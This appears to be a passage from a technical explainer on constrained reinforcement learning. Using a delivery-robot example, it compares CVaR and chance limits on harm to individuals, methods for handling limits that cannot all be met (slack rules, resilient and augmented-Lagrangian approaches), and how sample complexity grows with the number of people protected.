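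A CVaR limit implies a chance limit. CVaR is the average loss over the worst fraction β of outcomes, so it can't be lower than the smallest loss among them. If the CVaR is at most d, the loss therefore exceeds d with probability at most β. The CVaR is also never lower than the average over all outcomes, so the expected loss stays within d too. A chance limit doesn't bound the CVaR or the expected loss. If route A's harm rose from 4 to 400, the robot could still take A on a tenth of trips under the chance limit, for an expected harm of 40. Under the CVaR limit, it could take A on only 2.5 trips in 10,000.

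Chow and colleagues recommend chance constraints when there is a well-defined failure, such as a robot hitting an obstacle. A chance constraint also requires less of the harm measure, because the designer only has to decide which losses are too large. Squaring a person's losses changes their mean and CVaR, but the chance that the loss exceeds 2 is the same as the chance that its square exceeds 4.

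Limiting the variance of a person's harm would be a mistake, because constant harm has zero variance however large it is. For example, if the robot always takes route A, person 1's harm is always 4. Bonetti (2022), in *Algorithms for Reward-based Coherent Risk Measures in Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, shows the same problem with a simulated gardening robot. The robot can drive to its goal quickly or slowly, or quit at once by driving onto the grass, where it might hit people. Quitting always earns the lowest possible reward, so its rewards hardly vary. A score that subtracts a large enough multiple of the variance therefore ranks quitting first, whereas CVaR never does.

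### One person's risk and the risk of harming anyone

A low limit on each person's risk can still leave a high chance that somebody will be harmed. If 100 people each face an independent risk of 1%, the chance that at least one of them is harmed is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. By the same arithmetic, one person who faces a 1% risk per trip faces a 63% risk over 100 trips, so the limit δ is meaningful only once the designer has fixed the period it covers.

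An operator who wants to avoid any accident needs a joint limit, which caps the probability that anyone's loss exceeds ℓ. The simplest way to get one is to give each of n people a limit of δ/n. This keeps the joint risk at or below δ because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). For 100 people and a joint limit of 1%, each person's limit is 0.01%.

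Splitting the limit can make it stricter than necessary, depending on whether people's harms coincide. If the risks are independent, the split adds almost no unnecessary caution, because the joint risk is 0.995%. But if the only danger is a fire that would hurt all 100 people at once, the joint risk equals each person's risk, and splitting the limit makes it 100 times stricter than necessary.

The split also makes the limits harder to check. If the true risk were 1%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no harm in 300 episodes, so such a result is reasonable evidence that the risk is lower. For a risk of 0.01%, equally strong evidence takes about 30,000 episodes without harm. An agent that learns from its own mistakes has the same difficulty, because it would see such a harm only once in 10,000 episodes on average.

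A designer who can simulate the whole task can avoid the split by adding a cost that is 1 if anyone's loss exceeds ℓ and 0 otherwise. The expected value of this cost is the joint risk, so limiting it is an ordinary constraint. But a joint limit alone doesn't spread the risk. If the probability that the delivery robot harms anyone must be at most 0.1, the robot earns the most reward, 2.8, by taking A on a tenth of trips and never taking B, which puts all the risk on person 1. The union-bound split limits each resident's risk to 0.05, which halves person 1's risk and lowers the reward to 2.7.

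Chance limits on each person's harm also control total harm poorly. Under the limits of 0.1 each, both residents have a value at risk of zero once the worst tenth of trips is set aside. But total harm is 4 on a fifth of trips, so its value at risk is 4. CVaR avoids this problem because the CVaR of a sum never exceeds the sum of the CVaRs. Limiting each person's CVaR to d_i therefore caps the CVaR of total harm at the sum of the d_i.

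### Training with a running total

Most reinforcement learning relies on dynamic programming, which computes a state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) explains that the CVaR of a whole episode's return has no such recursion in the original MDP. This is because the current state doesn't record how much harm person 1 has already suffered, which affects whether one more harm of 4 puts them in the worst tenth of outcomes.

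The classical remedy is to add the running total to the state. Chow and colleagues cite a proof that the best policy under a CVaR limit then depends only on the current state, the time step and the total so far. The delivery robot could then stop taking route A once person 1 has had 25 such trips in a hundred. With two residents, the state must include a separate total for each.

Chow and colleagues' method is a Lagrangian method with one extra variable, t. In the notation used here, each round runs a batch of episodes with the current policy and then makes three updates:

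- If more than a fraction β of the episodes had a loss of at least t, t rises. If fewer did, it falls.
- The policy moves towards higher reward and a lower average of λ(L − t)₊/β, so only episodes with a loss above t incur a penalty.
- The multiplier λ changes as in any primal-dual method, with t plus the average of (L − t)₊/β in place of the expected harm.

The step sizes make t move fastest and λ slowest, so t nearly settles at the value at risk before the policy changes much. A chance constraint doesn't need t, because the loss size ℓ is fixed and the penalty is λ for every episode whose loss exceeds ℓ. Chow and colleagues prove that, with a single constraint, the method converges to a locally optimal policy, meaning that no small change would improve it.

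In the first test, a buyer had to decide when to accept a fluctuating price. The constrained versions required either that the average of the worst 5% of costs (CVaR) be at most 3, or that the probability of the cost reaching 3 be at most 5%. Some versions updated the policy after each batch of complete episodes (policy gradient), while others also learned a value estimate as they went (actor-critic).

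| Training method | Average cost | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, no limit | 1.177 | 4.005 | 4.464 |
| Policy gradient, CVaR limit | 1.997 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| Actor-critic, no limit | 1.113 | 3.220 | 3.331 |
| Actor-critic, CVaR limit | 1.343 | 1.290 | 2.208 |
| Actor-critic, chance limit | 1.817 | 2.300 | 4.006 |

The last row shows the weakness of chance limits in practice. The policy met its limit, with a value at risk below 3, but its average cost in the worst 5% of cases was higher than with no limit at all. The results also show that training can stop well short of the true optimum. The actor-critic policy with the CVaR limit satisfies the chance limit too, at a lower average cost, so training under the chance limit should have found a policy at least as good. Both CVaR-limited policies were well inside the limit of 3, which means they accepted a higher average cost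 to be more cautious than the limit required. Chow and colleagues attribute this slack to local optimality.

In the second test, the task was to choose advertisements for visitors to a website, using a simulator built from real data. Each episode covered one user's visits, so the worst 5% of episodes belonged to the users who clicked least. The limit required those users to average at least 0.12 clicks. Policy gradient raised their average from 0.037 to 0.126, while the average over all users fell from 0.396 to 0.287. Clicks measure the company's benefit more than the user's. But when each episode involves a different person, a single CVaR limit protects the worst-treated people without the designer having to identify them.

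These methods need a lot of data because most episodes contain no information about the tail. With β at 5%, only about one in twenty has a loss above t. Chow and colleagues used 500,000 sample episodes in the first test and a million in the second. Even so, *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) describes policy gradients computed from whole episodes as the common practical approach.

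Lu and colleagues' agent first learns the full distribution of costs for short moves between nearby places. A search algorithm then joins these moves into a long route and rejects any extension that would push the CVaR of the total cost over the limit. If a resident's limit changed, the search would have to run again, but the agent would not need retraining. But the agent learns the short moves without regard to the limit, so the moves available to the search may be needlessly harmful.

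### Why tracking a risk level can hide danger

A running total can take any value, which makes it awkward to store in a table, so researchers hoped to track something simpler, based on a second formula for CVaR. This formula multiplies the probability of each outcome by its own factor of up to 1/β, with the factors chosen to make the expected loss as high as possible while keeping the total probability at 1. If the robot takes route A on 2.5% of trips and β is 0.1, the probability of harm can rise tenfold to 0.25, and the expected loss is 1, as before.

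In a multi-step task, an algorithm can apply these factors one transition at a time and track a risk level y, which starts at β and changes with each factor. Since y is always between 0 and 1, a modest grid of values covers it. A single run also seemed to produce the best policy for every β.

*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions* (2023) shows that this kind of decomposition can return suboptimal policies for CVaR, although a related one finds the best policy for VaR. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, explain the failure with a two-step task in which β is 0.5. The agent first moves to one of two states with equal probability. In the worse state, the policy takes action 1 if y is above 0.5 and action 2 otherwise.

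When the policy runs, y stays at 0.5, so the agent takes action 2 in the worse state. Visits to that state make up exactly the worst half of all outcomes. Giving them their full weight would require raising y to 1 there, but the policy would then switch to action 1. The calculation therefore never counts action 2 at full weight, and the policy's calculated score is better than its true score.

Godbout and Durand prove that errors of this kind never make the calculated CVaR worse than the true one. This is dangerous for a limit on someone's harm, because training can accept a policy whose worst losses are over the limit. The calculation is always accurate for policies that ignore y, but those may not be the best ones.

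A single policy can't be optimal for every β either. In the same task, an agent that starts with β at 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 can reach the same state with y at 0.5, but the best action there differs for each β. Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each risk level. Their proofs cover deterministic policies in tasks with finitely many states and steps.

### One auxiliary variable for each person

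Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, avoid both the running total and the risk level by applying CVaR to single steps. They draw a state-action pair from the occupancy measure and limit the CVaR of the harm it does. Each constraint has its own auxiliary variable t_i. Once t_i is fixed, the limit is an ordinary expected-cost limit with a modified harm function (Lee and colleagues write it in terms of rewards):

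c_i′(s, a) = t_i + (c_i(s, a) − t_i)₊ / β

Replacing (x)₊/β with other functions g(x) gives a family of risk measures called optimised certainty equivalents. The method covers all of them, and it also lets a designer combine limits on average harm with limits on risk.

For fixed t_i, the problem is a standard CMDP, so the duality gap is zero by Paternain and colleagues' theorem. The delivery robot has one step per episode, so the difference between a step and an episode doesn't matter yet. With t_1 = t_2 = 0 and β = 0.1, route A's modified harm to person 1 and route B's to person 2 are both 40. With multipliers of 0.2 and 0.15, all three routes are worth 2, and the dual value is 2 + 0.2 + 0.15 = 2.35, which is the best reward under the CVaR limits.

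A poor choice of t_i lowers the reward but never weakens the protection, because the CVaR is the minimum over t and any other t overestimates it. With t_1 = t_2 = 0.5, the robot can take routes A and B on only 1.4% of trips each, for a reward of 2.2. With t_1 = 2, even route C has a modified harm of 2, so no policy can meet the limit of 1.

Searching for the best policy and the best t_i together is the difficult part. Suppose one policy causes person 1 a harm of 1 on every trip, and another causes a harm of 4 on 2.5% of trips and none on the rest. Both have a CVaR of 1. An even lottery over the two has a CVaR of 1.375, because its worst tenth of trips includes all the harms of 4, and the rest of that tenth are harms of 1. A lottery over two acceptable policies can therefore break the limit, which never happens with limits on expected harm. The usual proof of a zero duality gap depends on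 such lotteries, so it no longer applies.

Lee and colleagues respond with a partial Lagrangian. The multipliers handle the limits for fixed t_i, and an outer search looks for the best t_i. They prove that this gives the exact answer if a condition they call a constraint qualification holds. The condition requires a convex set of values of t that contains the best one and at least one other. For every t in the set, some policy must stay strictly under all the modified limits. For the robot, any t_1 and t_2 between −1/9 and 1 work. In a realistic task the designer can't know this set in advance, so Lee and colleagues suggest starting from a reasonable guess. They leave open whether the duality gap is always zero.

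The algorithm alternates between training a policy for the current multipliers and t_i, using a standard method such as PPO, and adjusting the multipliers and t_i using fresh episodes. At the end it returns the policy from one randomly chosen round, which is another case of drawing a policy once and keeping it. The convergence theorem shows that t gets close to a stationary point, where small changes no longer help, but it doesn't bound how far the returned policy might exceed someone's limit.

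In the navigation experiments, a simple simulated robot had to complete tasks while avoiding violations such as hitting obstacles. The results are averages over the last ten episodes:

| Task | Violations, ordinary PPO | Violations, Lee and colleagues | Reward, ordinary PPO | Reward, Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.76 | 0 | 24.29 | 2.58 |
| Circle | 206.74 | 0 | 60.18 | 39.19 |
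| Goal | 45.09 | 0 | 21.89 | 13.56 |
| Push | 38.48 | 0 | 0.93 | 2.42 |

The method removed every violation. It raised the reward in the Push task but cut it by almost nine tenths in the Button task. The table compares the method with an agent that had no constraints, so it doesn't show how much CVaR adds to an ordinary limit on expected cost. Ten episodes are also very few for measuring a rare harm. An agent that caused a violation in a quarter of episodes would still have about a 6% chance of completing ten without one.

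In a second set of experiments, simulated walking robots had to keep their speed down. After 5 to 18 million training steps, the auxiliary variable t matched the cutoff for the fastest fraction β of speeds, as the theory predicts. Lee and colleagues had to tune the step sizes for t and λ to keep t stable at this value. They note that the method takes more computation than ordinary constrained training, because every update of t and λ requires a nearly optimal policy. The experiments used one risk constraint per task, so they don't test the method with a separate t_i for each of many people.

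### Does a limit on each step protect a person over a whole episode?

A person cares about their total loss, and a limit on single steps could in principle miss harms that pile up. Bonetti proves that it does give protection. The result concerns rewards, but for harms it becomes

CVaR_β(L_i) ≤ CVaR_β(harm in one step) / (1 − γ)

where L_i is now person i's discounted total over the episode. The proof is short. For any t, let T = t/(1 − γ), the discounted total of a steady harm of t at every step. An episode's total can exceed T only because of steps whose harm exceeds t, so

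(L_i − T)₊ ≤ Σ_k γ^k (c_i(s_k, a_k) − t)₊

If we average both sides, divide by β and add T, the right-hand side becomes the CVaR formula for one step, divided by 1 − γ. Choosing the best t completes the proof. Lee and colleagues include the factor 1/(1 − γ) in their constraints, so a policy that meets their limit d_i also keeps the CVaR of person i's discounted total at or below d_i.

*Risk-averse optimization of reward-based coherent risk measures* (Bisi and Restelli, 2023) describes per-step measures as proxies for the risk of the whole return. Such a proxy can be much too strict. If harm is never negative, the proxy can overstate the true CVaR by a factor of up to 1/β, which is ten when β is 0.1.

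The bound can be loose because the per-step measure depends only on the occupancy measure, which doesn't record whether harms fall in the same episode. If the robot's 100 trips are treated as one episode with 100 equally weighted steps, the factor is 100 instead of 1/(1 − γ). If the robot takes A on a quarter of trips, the per-step CVaR is 4 and the bound on person 1's total is 400. This bound is exact if the robot draws once, but the true figure is about 130 if it draws before every trip and 100 if it follows the rota. To bring the bound down to 100, the robot could take A and B on only 2.5% of trips each. Its reward would then be 2.35 per trip, whereas the rota earns 5.5 and keeps everyone's total at 100.

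The per-step measure accounts for some harms that nearly vanish in a discounted total. With γ = 0.99, a harm 500 steps into an episode adds only 0.7% of its size to the total. But as β approaches zero, the per-step CVaR approaches the worst harm that can happen at any step, however late. The per-step measure also distinguishes one large shock from many small harms that add up to the same amount, which matters if a person can recover from the small ones.

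A designer can therefore train with the per-step limit and then measure each person's total loss in fresh episodes. If a person's worst totals are far below what that person will accept, the designer can raise d_i and continue training. There must be enough episodes to include the rare harms, but the per-step limit makes the initial d_i cautious.

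## What happens when no policy can keep every limit?

So far the delivery robot could always fall back on route C. If roadworks close it, every trip does 4 units of harm, to person 1 on route A or to person 2 on route B. Each person's limit is an expected harm of 1 unit, so the robot can take each route on at most a quarter of trips, which leaves half of all trips with no permitted route. The policy that comes closest to keeping both limits splits trips evenly between A and B. It puts both people 1 unit over their limits, so the Slater margin is now −1.

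Limits that are each reasonable can still be impossible to meet together. In *Augmented Lagrangian methods for convex optimization with priority constraints*, Yamakawa, Yamanaka and Yamashita (2026) name three typical causes of an infeasible constraint set: a large number of constraints, conflicts between them, and noisy data. A designer who sets a separate limit for each of many people, based on imperfect measurements, risks all three.

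### The multipliers grow without bound

In primal-dual training, each update changes λ_1 and λ_2 by η times the corresponding person's excess harm. With route C closed, the two excesses add up to 4 − 2 = 2, so λ_1 + λ_2 rises by at least 2η per round. With the earlier step size of 0.25, the first seven rounds are unchanged because the robot didn't use route C in them. After that, the robot keeps alternating between A and B, and every two rounds add 0.5 to each multiplier.

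| After round | λ_1 | λ_2 | Worth of A | Worth of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 0 | −3 |
| 100 | 25 | 25.25 | −90 | −93 |
| 1,000 | 250 | 250.25 | −990 | −993 |

The penalties soon outweigh the reward. If we scale the weights on the reward and the two harms to add up to 1, the reward's weight after 1,000 rounds is about 0.002. A 1% error in the estimate of route A's harm then changes the route's worth by 10, as much as its entire reward. Even with perfect estimates, the robot eventually splits its trips evenly, however much larger A's reward is. Raising A's reward to 100 would only delay the alternation until λ_1 grew enough to offset the increase.

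In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) explain that when a neural network agent takes a long time to discover how to satisfy a constraint, the constraint's multiplier can become very large, which causes very large policy updates and destabilises learning. They keep the updates bounded by rescaling the weights on the main task and the constraints to add up to 1. However, this leaves little or no weight on the main task while the agent is still looking for a policy within the limits. If no such policy exists, the main task's weight stays at or near zero.

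A multiplier that keeps growing can be a sign that no policy can keep every limit. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) gives every state its own limit and multiplier, and proves that the multiplier goes to infinity in states where no policy can meet the limit. In a finite training run, though, it is hard to tell a diverging multiplier from a large one. For example, when route A carried urgent medicine, the correct value of λ_1 was 249.5 even though the limits were compatible.

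The dual value D(λ) gives a more reliable warning, because it is an upper bound on the reward of any policy that keeps every limit. With only A and B open, every policy earns at least 8, but by round 4 D(λ) has fallen to 7.75, so no policy can keep both limits. This proof requires the exact best response, because a badly trained network would make D(λ) look too low and could cause a false alarm.

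### Checking the limits before training

If the designer knows the transition probabilities and can list the states, a linear programme can answer the question in advance. It keeps the flow equations and finds the smallest t for which some policy satisfies

V_ci(π) ≤ d_i + t for every i

The smallest t is the Slater margin with its sign reversed, so the limits are compatible if this t is zero or negative. For the robot, adding the two inequalities gives 4 ≤ 2 + 2t, so the smallest t is 1.

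When limits clash, there is also a short proof that anyone can check. It consists of non-negative weights w_i for which

Σ_i w_i V_ci(π) > Σ_i w_i d_i for every policy π

Here w_1 = w_2 = 1 works, since 4 is more than 2. To check such weights, we only need to find the policy with the least weighted harm, which we can do by solving an ordinary MDP. We can use the diverging multipliers to choose weights to try. After 1,000 rounds λ_1 and λ_2 are almost equal, which matches the equal weights in the proof.

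A failed training run is much weaker evidence that no policy can keep every limit. *SafeExplorer* (2026) reports tests of two CMDP solvers on simulated robots, with a cost of 1 for a fall and a budget of 0.05. Both solvers stayed within the budget on one robot. On two others, the cost settled above the budget, at up to 19 times its value. These results don't show whether the budget was impossible to meet or the solvers missed a policy that would have met it.

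*Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros, 2024) combines the test with a fallback policy. Its algorithm requires known transition probabilities. It alternates between finding an occupancy measure that the agent can achieve and finding the nearest point that satisfies the limits. The two points meet if the limits are compatible. Otherwise, they settle as close together as possible, and the remaining gap shows the designer in which direction to loosen the limits. The algorithm reports that the limits are incompatible when the occupancy measure has almost stopped changing but still breaks a limit. With linear limits, it converges to the policy with the highest reward among those closest to satisfying them.

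Grontas and colleagues tested this on a 25 × 25 grid with 45 obstacles, where an agent had to travel between opposite corners. One limit covered collisions and the other covered path length. Cutting the allowed collision probability from 0.0002 to 0.00002 made the two limits incompatible. With a loose limit on path length, the agent mostly avoided obstacles. With a tighter one, it appeared to choose at random between taking an unsafe path to the destination and wandering around a safe part of the grid.

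With many limits, an operator also needs to know which ones clash. One procedure removes each limit in turn and repeats the check on the rest. If the rest still clash, the removed limit stays out, and otherwise it goes back in. After one pass through all n limits, the remaining limits still clash, but removing any one of them would make the others compatible. Suppose a third resident suffers a harm of 1 on every trip and has a limit of 2. The procedure discards that limit and keeps the other two, so only persons 1 and 2 need to negotiate.

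The result can depend on the order in which limits are removed, and finding the smallest clashing set is NP-hard. In small tasks, though, the set can't be large. By Helly's theorem on overlapping convex sets, any clashing set contains a clashing subset of at most |S|(|A| − 1) + 1 limits, for |S| states and |A| actions. With one state and two routes, every clash can be traced to the limits of at most two people, even if the robot passes a thousand homes.

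### Declining the task

Before loosening anyone's limit, the designer can check whether the robot could decline some trips and stay at its depot. If declining a trip earns nothing and harms nobody, the robot can take A and B on a quarter of trips each and decline the other half. Its reward is then 4.5, and both limits hold.

This stops working if somebody depends on the delivery. Suppose a missed delivery does the customer 4 units of harm and the customer's limit is also 1. The robot can take A on at most a quarter of trips, and the same cap applies to taking B and to declining, so again at least a quarter of trips have no permitted option. Any two of these three limits are compatible, so checking them in pairs would miss the conflict. An inaction baseline would also hide it, because the customer's loss would not count as harm.

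### Who bears the excess?

If the robot can't decline, at least one person must suffer more harm than their limit allows. The usual approach gives each person a slack e_i ≥ 0, relaxes their limit to V_ci(π) ≤ d_i + e_i, and makes the slack as small as possible. If several policies tie, it selects the one with the highest reward. With two or more people, there are different ways to define "small", and each distributes the harm differently.

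| What the designer minimises | Share of trips on A | Harm to person 1 | Harm to person 2 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people over their limit | 100% | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Sum of the slacks | 75% | 3 | 1 | 9.5 |
| Sum of the squared slacks | 50% | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Largest slack | 50% | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Person 1's slack, then person 2's | 25% | 1 | 3 | 8.5 |

The sum of the slacks is 2 for any share of A between 25% and 75%, so the choice within that range depends on the reward. A earns slightly more than B, so the optimal share of A is 75%, and person 1 bears the whole excess. Squaring the slacks before adding them penalizes one large excess more than two small ones with the same total, so the two residents share the excess.

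The squared rule and the largest-slack rule give different results when more people live on one route than on the other. Suppose route B passes a building with ten residents, who each suffer 4 units of harm per trip and have a limit of 1. Minimising the largest slack still gives everyone a harm of 2. Minimising the squared slacks moves trips to route A, where person 1 suffers about 2.8 and the ten others about 1.2 each. The result of the squared rule depends on how many people each route affects, so a person who lives alone on a route bears more harm.

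Minimising only the largest slack can also leave people unprotected. Suppose a third resident has a limit of 1 but suffers a harm of 5 on every trip, whichever route the robot takes. The largest slack is then always 4, so all policies tie, and the robot always takes A for the extra reward. Leximin avoids this by minimising the largest slack, then the second largest, and so on, which brings persons 1 and 2 back to a harm of 2 each.

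Most of these rules require a common unit of harm, although separate limits don't. If the designer doubles the scale for person 1's harm and limit, minimising the sum of the slacks moves the entire excess to person 2. The designer could instead measure each excess as a percentage of the person's limit, but then people with generous limits would have to accept larger excesses.

Grontas and colleagues' method measures distance between occupancy measures. It doesn't depend on the units of harm, because rescaling a person's harm and limit together doesn't change which occupancy measures are allowed. But it therefore counts trips rather than harm. If route A did 8 units of harm to person 1, minimising the squared slacks would give harms of 2 to person 1 and 3 to person 2. The occupancy method would give 3.5 and 2.25, so person 1 would suffer more, even though each trip hurts person 1 more.

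People who set their own limits may have a reason to exaggerate. Under the squared rule, if person 1 asks for a limit of 0 instead of 1, their harm falls from 2 to 1.5 and person 2's rises to 2.5.

Constraints can be ranked by priority without measuring their violations in a common unit. Yamakawa and colleagues define a solution that first minimises the violation of the high-priority constraints, then minimises the violation of the others without making the first any worse, and only then optimises the objective. Ranking people is hard to justify, since whoever comes second bears the whole excess. Drawing lots for first place would give both residents an expected harm of 2. Ranking harms is easier to defend, such as by putting everyone's limit on injury ahead of anyone's limit on noise.

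### Resilient constrained reinforcement learning

In all these rules, reward only breaks ties. Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2024), in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, instead weigh reward against slack, for designers who don't know in advance which limits are achievable. The designer chooses a relaxation cost h(e), which is zero when nothing is loosened and grows with the slack. The agent then chooses its policy and the slacks together:

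maximise V_r(π) − h(e) subject to V_ci(π) ≤ d_i + e_i for every i

Loosening a limit further adds less and less reward, because the best achievable reward is a concave function of the limits. If h is convex, each further bit of loosening also increases h by more. Ding and colleagues call a point a resilient equilibrium if the marginal increase in h from loosening person i's limit equals the marginal gain in reward, which is the multiplier λ_i. They prove that an equilibrium always exists and that it is unique if h is strictly convex.

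Suppose h(e) = α(e_1² + e_2²), so that the marginal penalty for loosening person i's limit is 2αe_i. With route C closed and α = 1, the slacks are 1.125 and 0.875. The robot takes A on about 53% of trips, and the harms are 2.125 and 1.875. The multipliers are 2.25 and 1.75, which make both remaining routes worth 1. With α = 0.25, loosening is penalized less, and the harms become 2.5 and 1.5. As α grows, both harms approach 2, the value under the squared rule.

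The algorithm adds one update to the usual primal-dual method. In each round, it changes each slack e_i by η times the difference between the multiplier and the marginal penalty, λ_i − 2αe_i. A limit therefore loosens when harm to that person has become hard to avoid. The algorithm then updates the multipliers using the excess over the loosened limits, d_i + e_i, instead of the original limits, d_i.

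The multipliers no longer diverge, because a rising λ_i loosens its limit until the excess disappears. The proofs require only that some policy stays strictly within the limits after some loosening, which is a much weaker condition than Slater's. After T rounds, the average loss in the objective and the average violation of the loosened limits are both of order 1/√T. A second version uses the optimistic updates described earlier. Under stricter conditions, its last policy and slacks come within ε of the best after a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε².

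Ding and colleagues first tested both versions on a random problem with 20 states, 5 actions and one floor on utility. They set the floor at 8, which no policy could meet, since a linear programme gave a maximum utility of 5.56. The optimistic version converged for α = 0.03, 0.2 and 1, while the basic version oscillated at α = 0.03. In both versions, a higher α loosened the floor less.

In the other experiments, the agent had to monitor three areas, spending as much time as possible in the first while meeting floors of 7 and 9 for the other two. Given the rewards and the discount factor, these floors would take 70% and 75% of its (discounted) time, so they were far from compatible. On a 10 × 10 grid, the optimistic method without loosening produced a policy that never monitored the first area. With loosening, the agent divided its time between all three areas and earned more reward. Because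 the floors represented places to visit, these tests give little evidence about whether people would accept the resulting slacks.

### The closest feasible problem

Another method keeps reward out of the decision about how far to loosen. The augmented Lagrangian method replaces the linear penalty on harm with a squared one. In each round, the policy maximises

V_r(π) − Σ_i max(0, λ_i + ρ(V_ci(π) − d_i))² / (2ρ)

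where ρ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. The multipliers then change as in the ordinary method, with step size ρ.

When route C is closed and ρ = 0.25, the robot's best response in the first round is to take A on 75% of trips. From the second round on, it is to split trips evenly between A and B. The multipliers still grow by 0.25 per round, but the policy stays the same because they grow together. Ordinary primal-dual training would switch between always taking A and always taking B.

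Andrews, Carpentier and Taylor (2025), in *Augmented Lagrangian methods for infeasible convex optimization problems and diverging proximal-point algorithms*, prove that when the constraints of a convex problem cannot all be met, the augmented Lagrangian method converges, under mild conditions, to a solution of the closest feasible problem. That problem is to find the best objective value among the points that minimise the sum of squared violations. With a constant penalty, this sum is within order 1/k of its minimum after k rounds. *The Augmented Lagrangian Method Can Approximately Solve Convex Optimization* (2021) had already proved, under stronger conditions, that the violations converge to the smallest possible ones. A CMDP is convex in its occupancy measure, so these results apply when the problem is small enough to list its states.

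*Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya, 2026) adds priorities and applies the method to neural networks. In imitation learning, a network learns to copy an expert's actions. Designers add constraints because the expert may behave unsafely, but the constraints can conflict. Andrews and colleagues divide the constraints into a high-priority and a low-priority group with separate penalties, and let the low-priority penalty shrink relative to the other. If person 1 has priority, the least-penalty lottery gives person 1 a harm of 1.18 when the penalties are in a ratio of 10 to 1, and 1.02 when the ratio is 100 to 1. In the limit, as this ratio grows, the high-priority constraints hold exactly, provided that they are compatible with each other, and the violation of the rest is as small as possible.

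Their example is a simulated car on a closed track, where a pedestrian may suddenly appear on a crosswalk. The low-priority constraint caps the car's total acceleration, including braking. The high-priority one requires it to brake hard enough to stop before reaching the pedestrian. If the pedestrian appears late, the car can't satisfy both. The network learned from 1,000 expert drives, some of which ended too close to the pedestrian, and Andrews and colleagues tested each trained policy on 2,000 drives:

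| Policy | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| Expert | 18% |
| Acceleration limit only | 31% |
| Both limits, equal priority | 14% |
| Both limits, pedestrians first | 0% |

The acceleration limit alone made pedestrians less safe than they were with the expert, because the car couldn't brake hard enough. Giving both limits equal priority led to a compromise that broke both, as the theory predicts. When pedestrians had priority, the car broke the acceleration limit when it had to in order to protect them. No collisions in 2,000 drives is strong evidence that the collision rate is low, though a true rate of 0.15% would still produce that result about one time in twenty.

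The theorem doesn't cover the network itself, since the problem isn't convex in the network's weights. The example also has only one pedestrian. If a car could avoid one pedestrian only by endangering another, both pedestrians' limits would be in the high-priority group, so the method would minimise squared violations within that group.

### Does automatic loosening turn a right into a price?

People may regard a limit on harm to them as a right, and object to any method that loosens it in exchange for reward. The objection is sound against resilient constrained reinforcement learning with a quadratic cost, because that method loosens limits even when they are compatible. Suppose route C reopens, so the robot can again keep both limits. With α = 1, the residents' limits still rise from 1 to 2 and 1.75, and the reward rises from 5.5 to 8.625. With α = 10, the limits rise by only 0.1 and 0.075.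 No finite α keeps them at 1, because the first small loosening adds almost nothing to the quadratic cost but gains reward at the rate λ_i.

Adding a linear term of 3 per unit of slack to the relaxation cost keeps the limits at 1 while route C is open, because 3 is more than either multiplier. When route C closes, the slacks are the same as without the linear term. But if route A carried urgent medicine, λ_1 would be far above 3 and person 1's limit would be relaxed again, because the linear term only raises how large a multiplier must be before its limit is relaxed.

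The closest feasible problem doesn't have this weakness. It keeps every limit when the limits are compatible, however much reward the robot gives up. If they aren't compatible, both residents suffer a harm of 2, whatever route A earns. Refusing to choose a rule wouldn't protect anyone, because an ordinary primal-dual run would end with a policy that does 4 units of harm to one resident, and which resident would depend on the round in which training stopped. An explicit rule produces slacks that the operator can publish and the residents can contest.

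The operator could also stop the robot and ask the residents to renegotiate their limits. That respects their rights better than any automatic rule, and a delivery company usually has time for it. When a self-driving car detects a pedestrian late, there is no time to ask anyone, so its designers have to set the priorities beforehand.

Automatic loosening also creates a bad incentive, even when the rule doesn't depend on reward. With route C open and strict limits, the robot earns 5.5. If the operator closes route C and the limits loosen just enough to be compatible, the robot earns 9, so the operator gains 3.5 by removing the only harmless route. If the robot has to decline trips instead, its reward falls to 4.5, which gives the operator a reason to keep route C open.

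## How much more data and computation do more protected people require?

A street may have a thousand residents instead of two. If the designer knows how the environment behaves, each additional resident adds one inequality to the linear programme. Usually the agent has to learn this behaviour, and protecting more people may then take more data and training.

*Sample complexity* is the number of observations that guarantee a good policy with high probability. For many results, researchers assume a *generative model*, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action, so the agent doesn't have to explore. They also assume that the designer knows the rewards and harms, which leaves only the transition probabilities to learn.

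Under these assumptions, the designer can use the same data for everyone. If a simulated trip ends across person 1's driveway, the designer can look up the harm to all thousand residents without simulating another trip. So protecting a thousand people does not obviously require a thousand times as much data as protecting one.

The answer depends on whether small violations are acceptable. *Relaxed feasibility* means that the policy's reward is within ε of the best and nobody's harm is more than ε over their limit. *Strict feasibility* means that the reward is within ε of the best and nobody's harm is over their limit at all. For n people, |S| states and |A| actions, Buckley and colleagues prove that the following numbers of samples are enough, up to constants and logarithms:

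relaxed: n |S||A| / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

strict: n³ |S||A| / ((1 − γ)⁵ ε² ζ²)

Rewards and harms range from 0 to 1 per step, and ζ is the Slater margin. Both bounds extend those that Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022) proved for a single limit in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*. They also proved that no algorithm can improve on their strict bound by more than logarithmic factors, so the division by ζ² is unavoidable.

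### Why the relaxed bound grows with n

Buckley and colleagues' algorithm first samples the same number of next states for every state-action pair and uses their frequencies as estimated transition probabilities. It shifts the limits slightly and adds a tiny random amount to each reward to break ties. It then runs primal-dual training on the estimated model, rounding the multipliers to a grid after every update, and returns a mixture of all the policies produced during training.

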